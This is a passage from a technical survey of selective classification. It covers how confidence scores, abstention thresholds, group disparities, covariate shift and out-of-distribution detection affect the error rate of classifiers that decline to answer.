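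$$\text{selective risk}_Q - \text{selective risk}_P = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P(w, e \mid \text{answered})}{\mathbb{E}_P[w \mid \text{answered}]}.$$

A changed mix of inputs raises the error rate on answered inputs only if the answered inputs that become more common are also more error-prone. Suppose mammography software has equal coverage for dense and other breasts, but gets 4% of its answers wrong for dense breasts and 1% for others. If the share of dense breasts doubles from 34% to 68%, the error rate rises from about 2% to about 3%, although the software does no worse on any individual scan.

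Knowing $B$ alone doesn't help much if an operator also needs a minimum coverage. *Certify or Refuse* proves that for any valid procedure with only this knowledge, there are cases where it fails at least half the time to certify a risk limit and a coverage minimum that are both achievable, even with more data.

### Groups on which abstaining makes matters worse

The effect of a changed mix depends on how often the classifier answers, and how often it is wrong, in each group. Averages can hide large differences between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five data sets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the label. Networks learn to rely on the cue and fail on inputs where it suggests the wrong label.

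| Data set | Task | Misleading cue | Group that usually does worst | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | blond men | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | waterbirds on land | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | support device, such as a chest drain | patients with fluid but no device | mixed |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a Christian identity | toxic comments with such a mention | mixed |
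| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate logically | negation words | neutral pairs with negation | rises slowly |

Some of these groups are very small. CelebA has 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training photographs, and Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795. But a small group can matter a great deal. For example, chest drains are devices that treat fluid around the lung, so doctors may not yet have diagnosed the patients who have fluid but no device.

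Jones and colleagues found that average accuracy improved on all five data sets as the classifier abstained more, but the worst group's accuracy fell on CelebA. On MultiNLI, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Results were similar when they replaced the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies.

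Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that releases the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. On the worst groups, the real classifiers did substantially worse. The data sets made this result more likely, because earlier work had already shown that networks learn to rely on these misleading cues, and the team resampled the X-rays so that device and diagnosis agreed in 90% of the training cases. The finding is good evidence that abstention can widen gaps between groups, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) show in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* that the problem also occurs when models predict quantities.

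### When a higher threshold lowers accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the confidence score if the prediction is right and minus the score if it is wrong. (Their score is a rescaled softmax that equals zero when a two-class model is completely undecided.) At threshold $\gamma$, the classifier answers correctly if the margin is at least $\gamma$, answers wrongly if it is at most $-\gamma$, and abstains in between. If $H(t)$ is the fraction of a group's inputs with a margin of at most $t$, the group's accuracy among answered inputs is

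$$A(\gamma) = \frac{1 - H(\gamma)}{H(-\gamma) + 1 - H(\gamma)}.$$

A slightly higher threshold removes some right answers and some wrong ones. Accuracy rises if it removes a larger proportion of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. With $h$ as the density of the margins, the condition is

$$\frac{h(-\gamma)}{H(-\gamma)} \geq \frac{h(\gamma)}{1 - H(\gamma)}.$$

The theorem applies to margins whose distribution is symmetric around its mean and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of $H$ is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions meet both conditions, as do equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same spread. For a group with such margins, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the group's accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never improves it if accuracy at full coverage is below 50%.

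The following three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1, which corresponds to a softmax score of 0.88 in a two-class task.

| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Group's coverage at the threshold | Accuracy at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstaining helps the group that starts at 60%, but its gap to the strongest group grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. In the weakest group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so raising the confidence threshold increases the error rate among the answers that remain.

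The theorem fits CelebA, where accuracy for blond men is below 50% at full coverage. It does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where a long tail of confident errors makes the worst groups' margins asymmetric. Accuracy for these groups starts above 50%, then rises and later falls as coverage shrinks. Accuracy above 50% at full coverage therefore does not guarantee that abstention will help.

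### When deployment contains more of a weak group

The mixture formula also applies to groups, provided that the inputs within each group stay the same. Suppose the weakest group in the table makes up 2% of the source data and the strongest group makes up the rest. At a threshold of 1, coverage is 52% and selective risk is 5.2%. If the weak group's share grows to 20% in deployment, coverage falls only to 48%, but risk rises to 13.1%. Raising the threshold enough to bring risk back to 5.2% would make the classifier abstain on about 92% of all inputs. Nearly four in five of the few answers it still gave for the weak group would be wrong.

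Salem and colleagues measured a milder version of this change. They divided science questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, chose a single threshold to keep the error rate at or below 10%, and then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B, 32% with Llama-3.1-8B and 15% with Gemma-3-4B. Without the change in mix, it exceeded 10% in 9–11% of trials, already more than the 5% that the method is meant to allow. Hard questions were those on which the model itself had low confidence, and this definition might have made high error rates more likely. But when Salem and colleagues used another model's confidence to define difficulty, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 31–39% of trials.

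A changed mix also affects coverage if the classifier answers some groups less often than others. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They chose one threshold for 80% coverage, using the difference between the two highest logits as the score. On Waterbirds, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. The model with the largest gap had 82% overall coverage, but it would answer only 60% of images in a deployment consisting entirely of its least-answered group. Sahoo and colleagues prove that group coverages match at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. In that case, changing the groups' shares could not alter coverage.

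### Remedies and what they require

Jones and colleagues tried to close the gaps between groups before any abstention by training networks with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. The groups then had similar accuracies at full coverage, and abstaining generally improved all of them, though small gaps to the imaginary group-blind classifier remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Two MultiNLI groups got worse at very low coverage, but mislabelled data may explain much of that, since 17 of the 20 most confident examples that the researchers inspected had wrong labels. The main limitation of group DRO is that it requires a group label for every training example.

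Lee, Bu and colleagues (*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, 2021) aim for scores that are calibrated within every group. They prove that raising the threshold then never lowers any group's accuracy. Such scores would also protect against a changed mix of groups. If the classifier answers only at scores of 0.9 or more, at most 10% of its answers are wrong in every group, and hence in any combination of groups. Calibration on average is a much weaker property, because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another. The training method uses a penalty term to encourage calibration within every group but does not guarantee it. The method also requires group labels.

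Another approach is to give each group its own threshold. In Salem and colleagues' test with more hard questions, separate thresholds for each difficulty level kept the error rate within 10% in every trial for Qwen and Llama, but 11% of Gemma's trials still exceeded that limit. A stricter version, designed to protect all groups at once, reduced coverage even on unchanged data, from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. The error rate was about 2%, far below the permitted 10%. Small groups are also difficult to protect, because showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10% requires at least 29 labelled answers from that group, even if all of them are correct.

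*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a method that adjusts a finished classifier using only unlabelled data. The designer sets each group's coverage, and the method equalises the share of positive answers across groups. Error rates can still differ, because two groups can receive the same share of positive answers while far more of those answers are wrong for one group. The classifier also needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision, and the method assumes that whoever handles the rejected cases does so accurately and fairly.

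Changing the score instead can help on one data set and hurt on another. When Sahoo and colleagues used the highest logit alone as the score, the coverage gaps on Waterbirds shrank to 4–6 points, but overall risk rose by 1.5–2.3 points. On NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4–6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the original score gave a better combination of risk and coverage gap.

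The classifier in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) abstains from predictions that look unfair as well as from uncertain ones. These may be separate problems, because in the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstaining under uncertainty lowered the overall error rate but did not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups.

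Remedies that rely on group labels protect only the groups that somebody has thought to record. A hospital could set a separate threshold for patients without chest drains, but only after someone had noticed that the network's predictions depended on the drains.

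## How confidence scores behave on changed inputs

A change in the mix of inputs can raise the error rate even if every familiar input keeps its score. But a new scanner, or a camera in a different forest, also changes what the inputs look like, so the confidence score has to rank images unlike those the network was trained on. Covariate shift can therefore cause more errors, worse ranking, or both, and many published results combine the two effects in a single number.

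### How a wrong answer gets a high score

Training adjusts a network so that the correct class has the largest logit by a wide margin on the training images, but it doesn't limit the logits for other images. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that earlier layers extract from the image. This sum keeps growing as the features grow, so an image with extreme features can get a high softmax score even if no training image had similar features.

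Suppose a mammography classifier has two classes, and the difference between their logits is proportional to a single feature. On one scan the difference is 2, which gives the predicted class a softmax score of 0.88. If a new scanner doubles the feature for the same breast, the difference becomes 4 and the score rises to 0.98, but the prediction is no more likely to be correct.

If every scan came from the new scanner, doubling the leads would preserve the scans' order, and a higher threshold would correct the problem. But the order changes when a clinic uses both scanners. A scan that would have had a lead of 1 on the old scanner has a lead of 2 on the new one, so it ranks above an old-scanner scan with a lead of 1.5.

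### Multiplying the logits changes the ranking

Even without a shift, rescaling the logits can reorder softmax scores, as in the earlier example with three classes. Liang and colleagues explain why. Sort an input's logits from largest to smallest, $z^{(1)} > z^{(2)} > \dots$, and let $\Delta_j = z^{(1)} - z^{(j)}$ be the winner's lead over the class in place $j$. If someone multiplies all the logits by a constant $\lambda > 0$, the softmax score becomes

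$$s_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \geq 2} e^{-\lambda \Delta_j}}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how much each lead contributes to the sum. With two classes, the sum has only one term, so changing $\lambda$ does not change the order. With a thousand classes, as in the ImageNet photograph collection, the many classes with very low scores can together outweigh the runner-up.

Doubling all of a classifier's logits can reverse the order in which softmax scores rank two photographs. For example, the winning class's logit on photograph A is 5 above the runner-up's and 7 above each of the other 998. On photograph B, it is only 1 above the runner-up's and 12 above each of the others. The softmax scores are 0.52 for A and 0.73 for B, so B ranks first despite its smaller lead over the runner-up. Doubling the logits changes the scores to 0.999 for A and 0.88 for B, so A ranks first.

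As $\lambda$ grows, every term in the sum shrinks, but the term for the second-largest logit shrinks most slowly and eventually dominates. The order of the scores then depends only on $z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}$, the gap between the top two logits. Liang and colleagues prove this limit for the maximum softmax response and two other softmax-based scores, including entropy. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the scores approach $1/K$ for $K$ classes, and the small remaining differences rank inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit.

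Rescaling the logits can make a softmax score look better or worse without changing the classifier's accuracy. To avoid this, Liang and colleagues use the gap between the top two logits as the score and call it the "confidence margin". Their second score, the "geometric margin", first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector, so that it measures distances in feature space. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change how either score ranks inputs. LeCun and colleagues had already used the confidence margin in 1989 to reject unclear handwritten characters.

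Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference between softmax scores and margins with four round clouds of points, one in each quarter of a plane, and a classifier whose boundaries are the two axes. Rejecting points by softmax score at the original scale tends to remove those near the centre, while rejecting by margin removes those near a boundary. The point (1.5, 0.1) is far from the centre but almost on a boundary, while (0.4, 0.4) is closer to the centre but farther from the nearest boundary. The first point has the higher softmax score, 0.48 against 0.41, but its true probability of being classified correctly is 72%, against 96% for the second.

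In this example, multiplying the logits by about 6.7 turns the softmax scores into the true probabilities, and no score can rank the source data better than those probabilities. Liang and colleagues' claim that no canonical scale exists is therefore too strong. But a designer would need labelled data to find that multiplier, and a different one may be right after a shift.

The margin also gives some protection if the points move, because every accepted point is at least a certain distance from a boundary and a smaller displacement cannot change its predicted class. When Liang and colleagues moved each coordinate by a random amount of up to 0.5, the margin still ranked best. With displacements of up to 2, it lost its advantage at high coverage. They consider this less worrying because the classifier was then too inaccurate for anyone to deploy, but after a shift the operator may not know that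 accuracy has fallen so far.

The margin doesn't solve the problem of the two scanners either. Multiplying every input's logits by the same positive number leaves their ranking by margin unchanged, but the new scanner doubles the logits of only its own scans, so only their margins double.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

Temperature scaling uses the same operation to improve calibration, with $\lambda = 1/T$ for a temperature $T$. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis that includes the work with Papernot, reports that temperature scaling did little to improve the ranking of images from CIFAR-100. For a small network, it cut the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) from 0.142 to 0.008, but the area between the network's accuracy-coverage curve and that of a perfect ordering only fell from 0.086 to 0.085. For two larger networks,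 the area stayed at 0.033 in one and rose from 0.031 to 0.032 in the other. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped more, reducing the small network's area to 0.065.

The formula for $s_\lambda$ explains the limit. If the winning class's leads over the other classes, sorted by size, are each larger for one input than for another, the first input scores higher at every temperature. A mistake in which the winning class is far ahead of all the others therefore stays near the top of the confidence ranking. A single temperature applied to all inputs cannot add information about which of them are unfamiliar.

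Two inputs swap places whenever the temperature at which their scores tie lies between the old temperature and the new one, as it does for photographs A and B. Rabanser and Papernot also argue that swaps must be rare because two scores tie only at isolated temperatures, but this does not follow. How often swaps happen depends on the network, and in some networks they are very common.

### Repairs that carry over to changed photographs

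Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested 84 published ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. Many had softmax scores that were far worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than the classifiers' accuracy would suggest. The error rate of one, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never fell below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage it rose as the model answered fewer inputs.

To compare classifiers of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva normalise the AURC:

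$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{R - \text{AURC}^*},$$

where $R$ is the error rate at full coverage and $\text{AURC}^*$ is the area for a perfect ordering. The result is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1, on average, for a random one. The ten scans in the introductory example, with an AURC of 0.164, a perfect area of 0.050 and an error rate of 0.30, have a NAURC of 0.46.

With the ordinary softmax score, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a NAURC of 0.44. A temperature chosen for calibration lowered this to 0.35, and one chosen to minimise the AURC lowered it to 0.196, almost the same as using the gap between the top two logits as the confidence score (0.194). So changing the temperature can repair a ranking if the scale was badly wrong and the designer tunes the temperature for ranking. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the softmax score had a NAURC of 0.184, and no method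 noticeably improved on it.

The best score for EfficientNet-V2-XL, at 0.169, subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

$$s(x) = \frac{z^{(1)} - \bar z}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

The designer picks $p$ on held-out labelled data, and fewer than 500 images are enough for ImageNet. Because each input has its own divisor, doubling the logits of one photograph does not change its score. (The method needs more than two classes. With two, every input gets the same score.)

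This repair noticeably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. Cattelan and Silva trace the problem to underconfidence, not overconfidence. The affected networks give too much probability to the least likely classes, which matters most when there are hundreds of classes. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training techniques that replace hard labels with softer ones, but have not confirmed this.

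They then tested the scores on two changed collections, keeping the settings they had chosen on clean photographs. ImageNetV2 is a new sample collected by the original method, and ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, fog and other artificial corruptions to the original photographs. Classifiers that the repair had improved on clean photographs improved by similar amounts on ImageNetV2. For one network, ResNet-50, they also measured coverage, the share of each collection it could answer at its original accuracy of 80.8%. The repair raised coverage from 76.2% to 78.7% on ImageNetV2 and from 52.3% to 58.6% at the second of five corruption levels in ImageNet-C.

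Liang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They compared scores on source data alone and on mixtures of source and changed data. Corrupted photographs made up 95% of the ImageNet mixture. The other two mixtures had natural shifts. The iWildCam mixture included wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, and the Amazon mixture included product reviews by new customers. The table shows the AURC multiplied by 100, which is the selective risk in per cent averaged over all levels of coverage.

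| Classifier and data | Softmax, source | Margin, source | Softmax, mixture | Margin, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, ImageNet | 3.38 | 2.39 | 5.93 | 4.77 |
| ConvNext, ImageNet | 3.66 | 3.02 | 8.70 | 8.20 |
| ResNext, ImageNet | 4.11 | 3.17 | 10.3 | 9.38 |
| VOLO, ImageNet | 3.72 | 3.44 | 9.59 | 9.72 |
| FLYP, iWildCam | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| LISA, Amazon | 12.3 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

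On three of the four ImageNet classifiers, the confidence margin beats softmax by about as much on source data as on the mixture, so it seems to correct a weakness that softmax has even without the shift. The advantage is largest at low coverage, which matters for a clinic that wants only the safest answers. Averaged over coverage levels up to 10%, EVA's selective risk on the mixture was 4.5% with softmax and 0.24% with the margin. On iWildCam and Amazon, the two scores did about equally well.

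The new camera locations barely changed the AURC, so a visible change in the inputs doesn't always harm a selective classifier. But Liang and colleagues chose the top-ranked classifiers for iWildCam and Amazon from WILDS, a benchmark that tests accuracy under these shifts. The AURC might have worsened more with a less carefully chosen classifier.

### Scores built from a likelihood ratio

Margins and normalised logits use only the network's output. Heng and Soh instead derive scores from the ideal ranking of answers, which orders them by the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ of the densities of right and wrong answers. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses, implies that ranking by this ratio releases the fewest wrong answers of all the rules that release a given share of the right ones.

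Under covariate shift, the ratio has a useful property. Let $q(x)$ be the frequency of an input in deployment and $\eta(x)$, as before, the probability that the classifier is right on it. Then $p_c$ is proportional to $q\eta$ and $p_w$ to $q(1-\eta)$, so

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \propto \frac{\eta(x)}{1 - \eta(x)}.$$

The frequency cancels, and $\eta(x)$ stays the same because neither the classifier nor the right label for a given input has changed. The best order of two inputs that occur in the source data therefore doesn't depend on how common each becomes. For inputs that never occur there, a designer has to extrapolate.

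Heng and Soh show which assumptions make existing scores optimal. Softmax is optimal if it equals $\eta(x)$ for every input, which is a far stricter condition than calibration on average. The confidence margin is optimal if, in addition, nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. The odds of a correct answer are then close to the ratio of the top two softmax values, which is $e^{z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}}$.

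One kind of confidence score does not assume that the classifier is calibrated. A designer runs the classifier on labelled training examples, stores their features, and separates the examples it classified correctly from those it got wrong. A new input gets a high score if its features are closer to those of the correctly classified examples than to those of the misclassified ones.

The Δ-KNN score compares an input's distances to the nearest stored examples that the model classified correctly and to the nearest that it classified incorrectly. If the typical distances are 2 and 4 respectively, the score is $\ln 4 - \ln 2 = 0.69$. The score is optimal in theory if the sample grows without limit and the share of it used as neighbours shrinks to zero. The Δ-MDS score uses distances to the average features of each class, adjusted for how widely the features spread, and is optimal if the features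 in each group follow a normal distribution. Heng and Soh use these assumptions to explain the scores' form and do not require them to hold in practice.

Adding a multiple of the confidence margin to one of the distance scores gave the best results. The proof that such a sum is optimal assumes that the true densities have exactly the product form the sum implies, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

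They tested two classifiers on ImageNet and on mixtures of ImageNet with changed images. CLIP matches photographs to text descriptions, and EVA is a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The table gives the average AURC multiplied by 100.

| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Distance to nearest training examples, right or wrong | 9.8 | 5.6 |
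| Δ-KNN | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Confidence margin | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 5.1 | 3.9 |

An ordinary distance score did worse than softmax, because an example can be far from the training data and still be classified correctly. Separating correctly classified examples from misclassified ones removed much of that weakness, but most of the improvement came from replacing softmax with the margin, which requires no stored features. With only about one labelled image per class, adding Δ-KNN to CLIP's margin barely changed the AURC on clean ImageNet (4.81 against 4.83). Using the full labelled set lowered it to 3.98. On Amazon reviews, the best combination reached 13.6 on the changed mixture, against 13.9 for softmax alone.

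### Worse ranking or a less accurate classifier?

Rabanser and Papernot's ranking error is one of five terms in their bound on the gap to a perfect ordering at coverage $c$:

$$\text{gap}(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

| Term | Source of the gap |
|---|---|
| Bayes noise | some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best classifier errs on them |
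| Approximation error | the network is worse than the best possible classifier |
| Ranking error | the score accepts the wrong inputs |
| Statistical error | the test sample is finite |
| Remaining errors | training stopped short of the best solution, or the data have shifted |

The published formula for the approximation error is faulty. Suppose that every patient has a 30% chance of disease and the classifier always answers "disease". With a perfect ordering, all the answers accepted at 30% coverage would be right, but the classifier is right only 30% of the time, so the gap is 70 percentage points. The formulas attribute 30 points to Bayes noise and none to approximation or ranking. Measuring the approximation error as the shortfall from the best classifier's accuracy adds the missing 40 points. Even then, the terms overlap, because accepting the wrong inputs also brings in more ambiguous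 ones. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, so the list is more useful for finding causes of the gap than for calculating how much each contributes.

The bound on the shift term grows with the distance between the training and test distributions, but it doesn't explain how a shift could widen the gap. The shift could make the classifier less accurate, make its confidence scores rank predictions less well, or both.

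In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the gap grew as the shift became more severe. On CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, its area rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the heaviest of five corruption levels, according to Rabanser's thesis. The gap also grew on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect cancer in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs.

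A higher error rate accounts for part of this growth. For a score that ranks at random, the area at error rate $R$ is $-(1-R)\ln(1-R)$, which is 0.05 at 5% and 0.25 at 30%. But the ranking also got worse. The formula never exceeds 0.37, so an area of 0.106 is at least 29% of what a random score would produce. On clean images, the area of 0.004 is only about 8% of what a random score would produce if the network gets 5% of them wrong, a typical figure for CIFAR-10.

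Heng and Soh's results seem to contradict this. With the confidence margin, EVA's NAURC was 0.161 on ImageNet and 0.163 on the mixture with ImageNet-C, while CLIP's improved from 0.246 to 0.226. However, the ordinary AURC more than doubled for both models.

One can also calculate the error rates from their published figures, and then what the AURC would have been if accuracy had changed but NAURC had not. The table gives this hypothetical AURC for the confidence margin, again multiplied by 100. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same classes.

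| Classifier and mixture | Error rate, source → mixture | AURC, source | AURC, mixture, at the source NAURC | AURC, mixture, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, ImageNet-C | 11% → 21% | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| EVA, ImageNet-Sketch | 11% → 20% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-C | 16% → 33% | 4.8 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-Sketch | 16% → 21% | 4.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon | 27% → 28% | 12.4 | 13.3 | 14.1 |

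Lower accuracy explains all or most of the increase for photographs and drawings, but only about half for Amazon reviews, although the total increase there is small.

However, a mixture of clean and changed inputs can hide a poor ranking of the changed ones. Suppose half the images are clean, with 5% errors, and half are corrupted, with 60% errors. If a score ranks every clean image above every corrupted one but orders the images within each half at random, its NAURC is about 1 on either half alone but 0.28 on the mixture, because the mixture also tests how well the score separates easy images from hard ones. That ability is useful to a clinic that receives both kinds, but not to one that has replaced all its scanners and now receives only changed images.

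When Cattelan and Silva tested the changed collections without mixing in clean images, the NAURC did get worse. Every classifier ranked its answers less well on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. The decline followed a pattern also seen on clean data, where less accurate classifiers rank their answers less well. Results for six classifiers on ImageNet-C fitted the same pattern. A network that is 60% accurate on corrupted photographs ranks its answers roughly as well as another network that is 60% accurate on clean ones. In a companion paper, *On selective classification under distribution shift*, Cattelan and Silva call the decline slight and attribute it to the loss of accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and ranking is strong, but it does not prove that lower accuracy causes worse ranking, since harder images could damage both.

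At the second corruption level, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 80.8% to 58.9%. To restore 80.8% accuracy on the images it answers, the network must abstain on 41% of all images when normalised logits are used to score confidence. It would have to abstain on 27% even if the score ranked every correct prediction above every incorrect one, so imperfect ranking adds 14 percentage points. With the softmax score, imperfect ranking adds 21 points. At the heaviest corruption level, only 26.5% of predictions are correct, and even with perfect ranking the network could answer no more than a third of the images at the original accuracy.

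## When the true class is not among the labels

If a photograph shows something outside the classifier's list of labels, every answer is wrong, however high its score, so the classifier should always abstain. The choice is harder for a corrupted photograph, because the classifier may still be right and abstaining can lose a correct answer. New classes would therefore be the easier case if the classifier could recognise them. But a softmax score, like Chow's rule, leaves no probability for "none of these". The source data also contain no examples of new classes, so a designer can't use them to learn what such inputs look like or how high they score.

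### Finding outliers and avoiding errors

Removing every outlier (an input from outside the source distribution) can still leave ordinary errors, as in the earlier example of the hospital with two scanners. The table compares a perfect outlier detector with a perfect selective classifier on eight inputs to mammography software whose labels are normal, benign and malignant.

| Input | Software's label | Outlier detector | Selective classifier |
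|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scanner, healthy breast | right | answers | answers |
| Usual scanner, obvious tumour | right | answers | answers |
| Usual scanner, tumour hidden by dense tissue | wrong | answers | abstains |
| Usual scanner, harmless cyst labelled malignant | wrong | answers | abstains |
| New scanner, obvious tumour | right | abstains | answers |
| Rare lymphoma labelled malignant | right | abstains | answers |
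| New scanner, tumour missed | wrong | abstains | abstains |
| Chest X-ray | wrong | abstains | abstains |

Both systems answer four inputs, but half of the detector's answers are wrong. A detector that flags only inputs from new classes would reject only the chest X-ray, leaving three errors among seven answers.

The same conflict occurs with real detectors. Liang and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-O, a collection of other classes, and compared the confidence margin with ViM, a score designed to find outliers. ViM separated the two collections better, scoring a random known-class photograph above a random new-class one 94% of the time, compared with 77% for the margin. But it did poorly at separating right from wrong answers within ImageNet. As the classifier abstained more, selective risk rose with ViM and fell with the margin.

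Xia and Bouganis (2022) measured both kinds of separation in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes, where its error rate was 19%, and tested it on nine collections of new classes. For each score, the table shows how many of the inputs that should go to a person are accepted instead when the threshold keeps 95% of the correct answers.

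| Score | Wrong answers on known classes released | New-class inputs answered |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC | 54% | 30% |

Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it measures how strongly the network responds overall. ViM combines energy with a "residual", the part of an image's features that lies outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary. Both reject more images from new classes than softmax does, but they also accept many more misclassified images from known classes.

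Which score is better depends on how many inputs come from new classes and what those classes are. If the nine collections are weighted equally, these figures imply that energy gives fewer wrong answers than softmax only when new classes make up more than about 30% of the inputs. With ViM, the network answered 0.3% of random-noise images, against 57% with softmax. But it answered 80% of photographs from classes closely related to the known ones, against 60% with softmax.

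### SIRC: a softmax score with a penalty for odd features

Xia and Bouganis express the task as an average loss over the answered inputs. The loss is 0 for a right answer, $\beta$ for a wrong answer on a known class, and $1-\beta$ for any answer on a new class. The designer chooses $\beta$ but usually knows little about how many new-class inputs will arrive.

Their score, SIRC, combines a softmax-based score $s_1$ with a second score $s_2$ that tends to be lower for outliers, such as the negative of the residual. If $s_1$ is the maximum softmax response, the formula is

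$$s(x) = -\bigl(1 - s_1(x)\bigr)\left(1 + e^{-(s_2(x)-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = m - 3\sigma,$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s_2$ on source data. For an input with an average $s_2$, the last factor is 1.05, so the order is nearly the softmax order. At three standard deviations below average, the factor is 2, and a softmax score of 0.90 counts like one of 0.81 on an ordinary input. At six, the factor is 21, and even a softmax score of 0.95 counts for almost nothing.

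SIRC needs no examples of outliers, only a second score that is lower for them. If that score is useless, the result stays close to softmax alone. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than random guessing. Adding it to energy, as ViM does, raised the share of frames answered from 14% to 45%. Adding it to entropy, the softmax-based score used in SIRC here, raised the share only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

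### The optimal rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, asked what the best rule would be if the designer knew both distributions. Let $\pi$ be the share of new-class inputs in the traffic and $r(x)$ the chance that the classifier is wrong about $x$ if $x$ belongs to a known class. Let $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$, where $p_O$ is the density of new-class inputs and $p_I$ that of known-class ones. Abstaining costs $\varepsilon_1$ on a known class and $\varepsilon_3$ on a new one, and answering a new-class input costs $\varepsilon_2$. Comparing the expected costs of answering and abstaining gives the rule

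$$\text{answer if } r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \leq \varepsilon_1.$$

If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every abstention a loss of 0.3, Chow's rule says to abstain when the probability of error, counting both known-class and new-class inputs, exceeds 0.3. Suppose a scan has a 10% chance of being misclassified if it belongs to a known class. If 5% of inputs are new-class, the classifier should abstain when such a scan is more than about 5 times as common among new-class inputs as among known-class ones. If only 1% are new-class, the threshold rises to about 28 times.

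Costs are hard to set, so Franc and colleagues also studied two versions that use limits instead. Both minimise the error rate among the known-class inputs that the classifier answers. The optimal score is $r(x) + \mu g(x)$ in every version, and only the weight $\mu$ and the threshold differ. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) describe the rule as a straight line in a plane whose axes are the chance of error and the density ratio.

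Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached the same form independently. They minimise

$$(1-c_{\text{fn}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong and answered}) + c_{\text{fn}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{answered}),$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the known-class and new-class distributions and $c_{\text{fn}}$ sets the relative cost of answering an outlier. The classifier may abstain on no more than a fixed share of all inputs. The optimal rule is to abstain if

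$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,r(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,g(x) > c_{\text{in}},$$

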